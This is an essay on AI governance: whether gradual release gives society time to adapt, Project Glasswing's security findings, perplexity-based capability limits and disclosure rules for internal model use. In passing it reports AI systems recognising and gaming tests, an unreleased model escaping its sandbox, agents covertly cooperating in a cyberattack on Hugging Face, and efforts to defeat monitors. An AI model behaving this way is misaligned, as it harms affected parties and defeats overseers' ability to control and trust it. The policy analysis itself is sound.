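Some AI researchers expect companies to be more secretive about the most important models, those capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including revenue from sales, leaks by staff and the industry's habit of boasting.

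Competition currently limits how long a company can hold back its best model. Shlegeris expects that to change if one company pulls clearly ahead, because it could then use the model for its own research without losing customers to a rival. A two-month delay would also matter more if AI were speeding up its own development, since the public might learn about a model only after the company had used it to make irreversible decisions.

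## Does releasing AI gradually give society time to adapt?

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on three premises: that small steps reveal problems while the damage is still limited, that people learn about AI by using it, and that institutions respond to each model before the next one arrives.

### Are the steps small?

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A developer who expects such a jump can prepare only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. By 2025, OpenAI instead expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

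Gradual release gives society time to adapt only while progress stays fairly smooth. OpenAI wrote in a 2023 essay that AI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. If so, gradual release would help least in those final stages, when people would most need time to adapt.

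A developer can also make the steps larger by holding models back while it keeps improving them. If its models keep gaining one point a month on some scale, releasing every two months produces steps of two points, while releasing every eight months produces steps of eight. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this kind of unused progress an "overhang".

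### What users find out

Learning from real use matters more as laboratory tests become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release, and by the time customers discover it, criminals may have access to it too.

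People notice some problems much faster than others. Lawyers soon learned that chatbots invent court cases, because judges looked up the cases and could not find them. If chatbots slowly weaken students' writing, the decline will be harder to notice, because no one can see it in a single essay.

The lessons from each release also have to apply to the next model. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

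Whether gradual release gives institutions time to adapt depends on how quickly they can act compared with how often new models come out. If a company releases a model every four months, its engineers can change a safeguard in two weeks, well before the next release, but a law that takes three years will arrive nine releases later. Gradual release therefore gives developers time to fix their products, but legislatures can keep up only if their rules also cover models that do not exist yet.

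### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried releasing a model in stages long before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a small version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

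OpenAI used the nine months to let outside researchers study how convincing the model's text was, how extremists might use the model and how well software could detect its output. It reported no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI did not control when a model this large became public. In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

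The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a developer can release a model in steps and commission useful research between them. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much. It is also unclear whether the precautions agreed at Asilomar for recombinant DNA research prevented any harm, because the experiments may not have been dangerous.

Society also made poor use of OpenAI's 2019 warning that machines would soon write plausible prose. New York City's schools had no settled policy when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They blocked it on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May.

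OpenAI now says it handled GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AI to advance in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release was already iterative. Brundage's account is more convincing, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied the effects between them. OpenAI later changed how openly it began a release. It kept GPT-2 mostly closed until evidence accumulated, but opened ChatGPT to the public from the first day.

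### Using an adaptation buffer

When a company restricts a model, it usually delays the spread of the model's capabilities rather than preventing it, because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner argued that governments should therefore stop relying on keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of circulation. When a developer first demonstrates a capability, society gets a warning and an "adaptation buffer", a period in which to prepare before the capability becomes available to almost anyone.

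A buffer of length B is long enough to deal with a security flaw only if:

time to find + time to check + time to repair + time to install ≤ B

Bernardi and his co-authors describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, develop possible responses, put one into effect and start again. They call society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience. By their definition, the repairs people make during a buffer count as adaptation, but the restriction that creates the buffer does not.

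### Claude Mythos and the software flaws

Anthropic created a buffer of this kind when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations a model that was good at finding software security flaws, so that they could repair them before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners received the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic expanded the programme. BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).

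Repairs came much more slowly. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of what happened to the flaws. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November ones from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

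| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn or duplicates | 247 | 2,073 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not yet fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the project found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, and the ledger gained 15 fixes. Its 217 fixes cover about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws that Anthropic had validated and reported to maintainers. That is a fairer measure than their 0.6% share of everything found, because nobody has checked most of the findings. The ledger may also omit repairs that companies quietly made to their own software.

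The delay began with checking. By 8 October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It then offered maintainers a tool for scanning their own code, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked for all reports, checked or not. This moved work to the maintainers, who often look after free software in their spare time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real flaws of low severity.

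It is harder to say when the buffer ended. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model of similar general ability by about August, when fewer than 210 of the flaws had been fixed. But general ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, and Anthropic deliberately weakened the hacking skills of Fable, the related model it sold to the public.

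Four months would be tight in any case. Moody's estimated that flaws attackers already exploit typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in Poireault's magazine that October. At that pace, defenders would have one month to find, check and report a flaw.

Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and a few important repairs could justify the programme even if thousands of minor flaws remain. Garrity notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws, which could mean that the warnings came in time or that most of the flaws were never very dangerous. The model sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, so having more people to check and fix the code would have helped more than a longer head start.

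### Slow organisations and fast agents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of AI's effects to arrive slowly, even if the models improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to fully benefit factories because owners had to redesign buildings, rearrange production and train workers differently. Companies will have to reorganise around AI too, and they will move most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. For example, software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. Experiences like this make hospitals slow to trust new tools.

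A year earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made an influential case for expecting sudden change instead. The models of that time needed a lot of work to fit into a business, but a sufficiently capable agent could join a company as a remote employee does, by getting a login, reading the files and asking colleagues questions. Companies might then skip the intermediate models and adopt the capable agent all at once, in which case work would change suddenly despite years of gradual releases.

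Each side is probably right about different kinds of work. An agent can learn a company's code in an afternoon, but it cannot shorten a five-year drug trial or make a hospital's insurer accept liability. Slow adoption by organisations also doesn't protect society from criminals, who can use a hacking tool without anyone's approval.

Forecasts do not settle whether releasing AI gradually gives society time to adapt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their date for full automation of labour was 2116. The paper attributes the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. But respondents were instructed to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap is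 probably due more to one question being about "tasks" and the other about "occupations", so it is poor evidence that AI will spread slowly.

The lag also differs greatly between places. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries that adopt later could learn from earlier adopters' mistakes, as long as the harm does not cross borders. Bengio and colleagues emphasise a different delay for governments of countries that adopt early, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. They call this an "evidence dilemma", since acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

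### Steps too small to resist

Gradual change gives people time to object, but there may never be a good moment to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to people. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, depends less on the goodwill of its citizens.

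Gradual changes can add up to a large one without any single step causing alarm. Suppose a welfare office hands 5% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year. After 14 years, AI makes more than half of the decisions, and the office may have lost the staff who knew how to do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. They describe a possible future, and their most doubtful assumption is that voters would keep accepting changes that weakened them. Australians eventually stopped accepting the gradual spread of social media into childhood. But Americans rebuilt their cities around the car one road at a time, and by the time the drawbacks were clear, most of them could not easily live without a car. Anyone who relies on gradual release should therefore measure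 the total change over many years as well as the effect of the latest model.

### Competitors learn too

Competitors also learn from a release. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to the New York Times, and the company announced a rival chatbot in February 2023. Google had already built similar models, but ChatGPT showed that there was a huge market for them, which gave Google a reason to hurry.

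OpenAI anticipated this problem in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the drawbacks that could lead it to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Slowing down has drawbacks too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. OpenAI later said that a pause, which it dated to September, came "at a real competitive cost". The public had not used the model that escaped, so gradual release played no part in revealing the escape.

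### Someone has to act

A release can reveal a problem that nobody then deals with. In 2023, OpenAI promised to become more careful as its systems approached AGI, but Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objected that this was a promise to behave well only at some indefinite later time of the company's choosing.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance on concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI agents independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers make it easier to notice when a government fails to act, though they don't guarantee a good response.

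AI companies have sometimes taken precautions on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies had set out in advance how they would manage such risks, and they could add the safeguards themselves. But most of their commitments were voluntary, so a company under pressure could weaken them.

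### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to give people more time between steps. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

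On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman endorsed such limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Under the plan, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The plan resembles an adaptive speed limit, but it restricts how capable a model is rather than how widely people use it. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

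Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In simplified form:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^L

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, N is the number of tokens, and L is the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity is better. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be.

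Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' perplexity scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A shared test that scored whole passages instead of tokens would largely remove the problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could set one up fairly easily.

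The choice of perplexity has a more serious weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan's examples, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), were two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

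Kaplan also warned that companies could easily worsen a model's loss on purpose without making the model less capable. And a limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models behavior their developers did not intend. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is once all its training is finished, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

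The size of the loophole is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying text predictors had the same perplexity. Their capability still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight models' did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably do less, because companies would move staff and computing power to the stage it doesn't restrict.

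Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and add the problem of overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up quickly. They still favour the proposal because the delay would be useful in the meantime and developers could add further limits later. That is reasonable if an independent body can inspect the training methods and data, since a company gaming the measure would have little reason to report itself. An effective limit would also give the people repairing the flaws found by Mythos more time before a much stronger model arrived.

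## What should be disclosed about frontier AI, to whom and when?

A limit on AI development works only if people outside a company can find out what it is doing. Governments have begun to write disclosure rules that could make this possible. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has had rules for general-purpose AI since August 2025.

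### Rules in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Both Charnock and colleagues and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describe the code's terms.

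| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General documents | Public safety framework; public report with each released model | The same | Safety framework; detailed report on each model placed on the market |
| Internal use | Risk summary every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | Covered by the framework; detailed reports are due only for models on the market |
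| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

A safety framework describes how a company tests for and responds to catastrophic risk. Both state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A company may black out trade secrets and security details in its public documents, but it must justify each omission and keep the full version for five years.

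The public sees much less about companies' internal use of their models. Reports on internal use and reports of incidents are exempt from public-records laws in both California and New York. California will publish a yearly summary of incidents, without company names, starting in January 2027, and New York will do so a year later.

New York's law also requires large developers to register, and the state will publish the list. The state's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without another law. This makes the rules easier to correct, which is consistent with Collingridge's argument for keeping decisions correctable.

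Both states set a high threshold for reporting an incident. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly secure internal environment attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies can therefore keep many near misses from regulators, who could otherwise learn from them before serious harm occurs.

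### How internal models escape the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, identifies three gaps in these rules. One is unclear scope. Both state laws expect a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. One company might count a month of use by 200 engineers as extensive, while another might call it testing.

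The rules also suit products that stay the same between inspections, but internal models often change. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, but the company may have reported nothing, because it decides which changes are big enough to report and each one looked small.

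Regulators may still not know what to ask for. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but officials would first need to know that the developer had a model worth examining. New York's register will identify companies but not their internal models. Both states ask for summaries of risk assessments rather than the underlying test results, so officials have little to check the summaries against.

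Kwon and Casper think European law probably covers most models that a company builds into its own working tools in Europe, though nobody has tested this reading. But they expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework for such models, because the code requires detailed reports when a company places a model on the market.

Quarterly reports can also arrive too late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Quarterly reports are about 13 weeks apart, so if a company starts using a model internally on a random day and announces it six weeks later, the chance that a report falls due in between is 6/13, or about 46%.

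Lawmakers could close the first gap by covering models based on what they do, such as writing code for their successors, but regulators would have to rely on companies to tell them what their models do. Regulators could more easily verify compliance with a rule that companies must report a model once they have used a set amount of computing power to run it. However, that rule might cover a harmless model that runs all day and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

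### The White House accord and outside auditors

Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies will choose auditors before the standards are settled.

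Auditors can examine evidence that regulators receive only in summary. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the public learns nothing from an audit that stays private. Hiscott and colleagues report that the administration has also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI.

California is slowly building its own audit system. One new law lets the state approve independent auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. In November 2026, state officials recommended going much further, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and more openness about AI that does AI research (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor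 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). In Congress, an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum for AI rules, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

### What a useful report would contain

The laws say little about what a report on internal use should cover. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information.

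| Category | Example of a question | Why an outsider would want the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | To prepare for a sudden jump in ability |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review? | To judge how far an error could spread unnoticed |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | To learn whether the safeguards work under pressure |
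| Governance | Who may use the models, and which uses are forbidden? | To judge whether a few employees could misuse them |

If companies answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would have them answer the first two in the table, describe their safeguards, and list the worrying behaviours they watch for, with the planned response to each. The answers can be short. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company, which lets outsiders judge whether a day is long enough.

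They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. Regular reports would show gradual changes, and an early report would cover a powerful model that arrives between the scheduled dates. If little has changed, the company could mostly confirm its previous report.

In a standard from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues tie reports more closely to new models. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe. The report could usually focus on the company's most capable or riskiest model, and the same format would work for California, New York and the EU. Information about threats posed by a company's own staff would go mainly to regulators.

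The IAPS approach has better timing because the company has to make its case when it starts using the model, before its engineers come to rely on it. A company could still delay the report by describing the early weeks of use as testing. Regulators could prevent this by tying the deadline to a measurable event, such as the first day that more than 50 employees can use the model.

### Public and confidential reports

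Public reports reach people whom regulators would not think to consult. Customers can ask a company why its rival reviews more AI-written code, journalists can compare this year's promises with last year's, and researchers can look for patterns that no one at an agency is looking for. Professions also need public information to develop norms, because their members can't agree on sensible uses of AI if only a state office knows how they use it.

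Publication also helps outsiders challenge a regulator that does nothing. Doctors' groups could sue over the FDA's delay on e-cigarettes partly because the survey figures on teenage vaping were public, which made it easier to show that the delay mattered. Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which cannot create the same accountability.

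But some details are dangerous to publish. A precise description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. News that a company has begun a large training run would help its competitors. Companies may also be more candid in private.

Confidential reports are useful only if the recipient can understand them and act. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, six weeks before the law takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York will at least charge large developers for the office's costs, so the office need not compete with schools and hospitals for funding.

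States could also pool their expertise. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help a small office whose staff cannot cover biology, hacking and AI research on their own. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

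Companies should publish a summary of every report and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Many secrets also lose their value with time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to their public ones, then publish this after a short delay. A law could go further and require companies to publish most of each confidential report after a year, unless they can show that publication would still be dangerous.

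### Costs, rivals and paperwork

Companies object that reporting takes up engineers' and lawyers' time. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse tests the company already runs. This is plausible for the largest developers, but nobody has measured how much time reporting takes, and frequent changes to internal models could trigger many reports.

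Disclosure could also speed up a race between AI companies. If one reveals that it has moved half its computing power to AI research, its competitors may do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential or publish only a rough index. They would also distinguish a company's general methods for training a model to behave well, which it can usually describe safely, from the exact design of its monitors.

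The hardest objection to answer is that companies will write reports just to meet the formal requirements. A report can list a dozen safeguards without revealing that one of them is easy to defeat. Having to publish bad news may even discourage a company from looking for it.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement leaves a written record that others can use against them later. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. The written record would matter more if outsiders could check it.

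Outside testing is better than relying on written descriptions. David Rein, who works at the evaluator METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses that a written description of those systems would probably not have revealed.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, defends disclosure as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. It accepts that the state still needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. On this view, an imperfect disclosure form is acceptable in the first years if officials revise it as they learn which answers are useful.

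### The flash crash of 2010

Financial regulators have already had to work out how to monitor fast automated systems that belong to competing companies. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, with some shares selling for a penny.

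Everyone in the market could see the crash, but nobody could explain it because trading took place on many exchanges and private venues, and no single record linked their orders. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had to collect and match the data themselves. They published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September, nearly five months later.

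Their report traced the fall to a fund's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The fund's program set its selling speed based on trading volume, regardless of price. When high-speed traders began rapidly passing the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. The futures market began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

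Even that explanation was incomplete. The 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, although the futures exchange already held records of his orders. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of deceptive trading. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

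On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash and before it had been fully explained, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC could act this quickly because exchanges already had the power to stop trading, and a short pause does little damage if it turns out to be unnecessary.

A system for seeing all the trades took far longer.

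| Date | Step towards a consolidated audit trail | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes a single record of orders across all markets | Under 1 month |
| July 2012 | SEC adopts the rule | 2 years |
| November 2016 | SEC approves a detailed plan | 6½ years |
| Early 2019 | Exchanges replace the first contractor after missed deadlines | Nearly 9 years |
| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting | 10 years |
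| 2024 | Full system in operation | 14 years |

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost the industry $2.4 billion to build and $1.7 billion a year to run. Brokers and exchanges argued over who should pay, and critics warned that hackers would want a database of every investor's trades. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years.

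### Starting before a crisis

Monitoring frontier AI should be easier than monitoring share trading in one respect, because there are only a handful of leading developers and well over a thousand brokers. But AI companies have no common unit for describing what an agent did, whereas every share trade has a price, a quantity and a time. If an agent read a thousand files, wrote a program and started three other agents, one company could log this as a single task and another as thousands of actions.

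If an AI audit trail also took ten years to start working, each leading developer would probably release dozens of models in the meantime, so regulators can't wait for a complete system. They could first require developers to keep basic records in a common format, including when each internal model entered use, which tools it could reach, what changed and what went wrong. Kwon and Casper list such logs among the possible remedies. Nobody would have to read them all, but investigators could start with the evidence after an accident instead of spending months assembling it.

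A fast emergency measure should also come before a full explanation, as it did in 2010. California's recommendations include a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. An AI shutdown could do more damage than a five-minute trading pause if hospitals or power companies depended on the model, so officials would need to collect usage data early enough to know who uses it before they gave the order.

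### Which kind of visibility each design supplies

| Design | Visibility of use | Visibility of harm | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | Which companies build frontier models | None | Their internal models |
| Report before wide internal use | A new model's existence, abilities and planned tasks | Expected risks only | Changes after the report |
| Regular report on internal use | Tasks, independence and human review | Problems the company has noticed | Claims that nobody has checked |
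| Public usage statistics | How customers use AI, and how much | Very little | Downloaded models and the developer's own use |
| Incident reports | Very little | Sudden harm that people can trace to AI | Thinly spread harm, and near misses below the threshold |
| Outside audit | Whether the company's account is accurate | Weaknesses in safeguards | Anything the auditor cannot examine |

When a company reports on a model before using it internally, it can still easily change its plans, but this is also when people know least about the model's effects. Incident reports contain much better evidence of harm, but they come only after something has gone wrong. Each kind of report makes up for the other's weakness, so a regulator that could require only two kinds should choose these, and should count near misses as incidents.

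Usage statistics are better suited to public disclosure. Partnership on AI finds that companies hosting their own models can study how people use them without compromising privacy. People can also use these statistics to convert incident counts into rates. If incidents rose from 40 to 60 in a year while use tripled, incidents per use would have halved.

None of these designs would reliably reveal the hiring software that wrongly rejects one extra applicant in every 200, because no applicant would know to report it. Suppose that human recruiters reject 90% of applications. A standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

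n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If the usual rejection rate is 90%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point between software and human reviewers takes about 57,600 applications judged by software and as many judged by people. A journalist could not send that many fake applications, but a large employer could randomly assign real ones to software or a recruiter and give the results to a regulator. Employers have little reason to run such a test unless required to.
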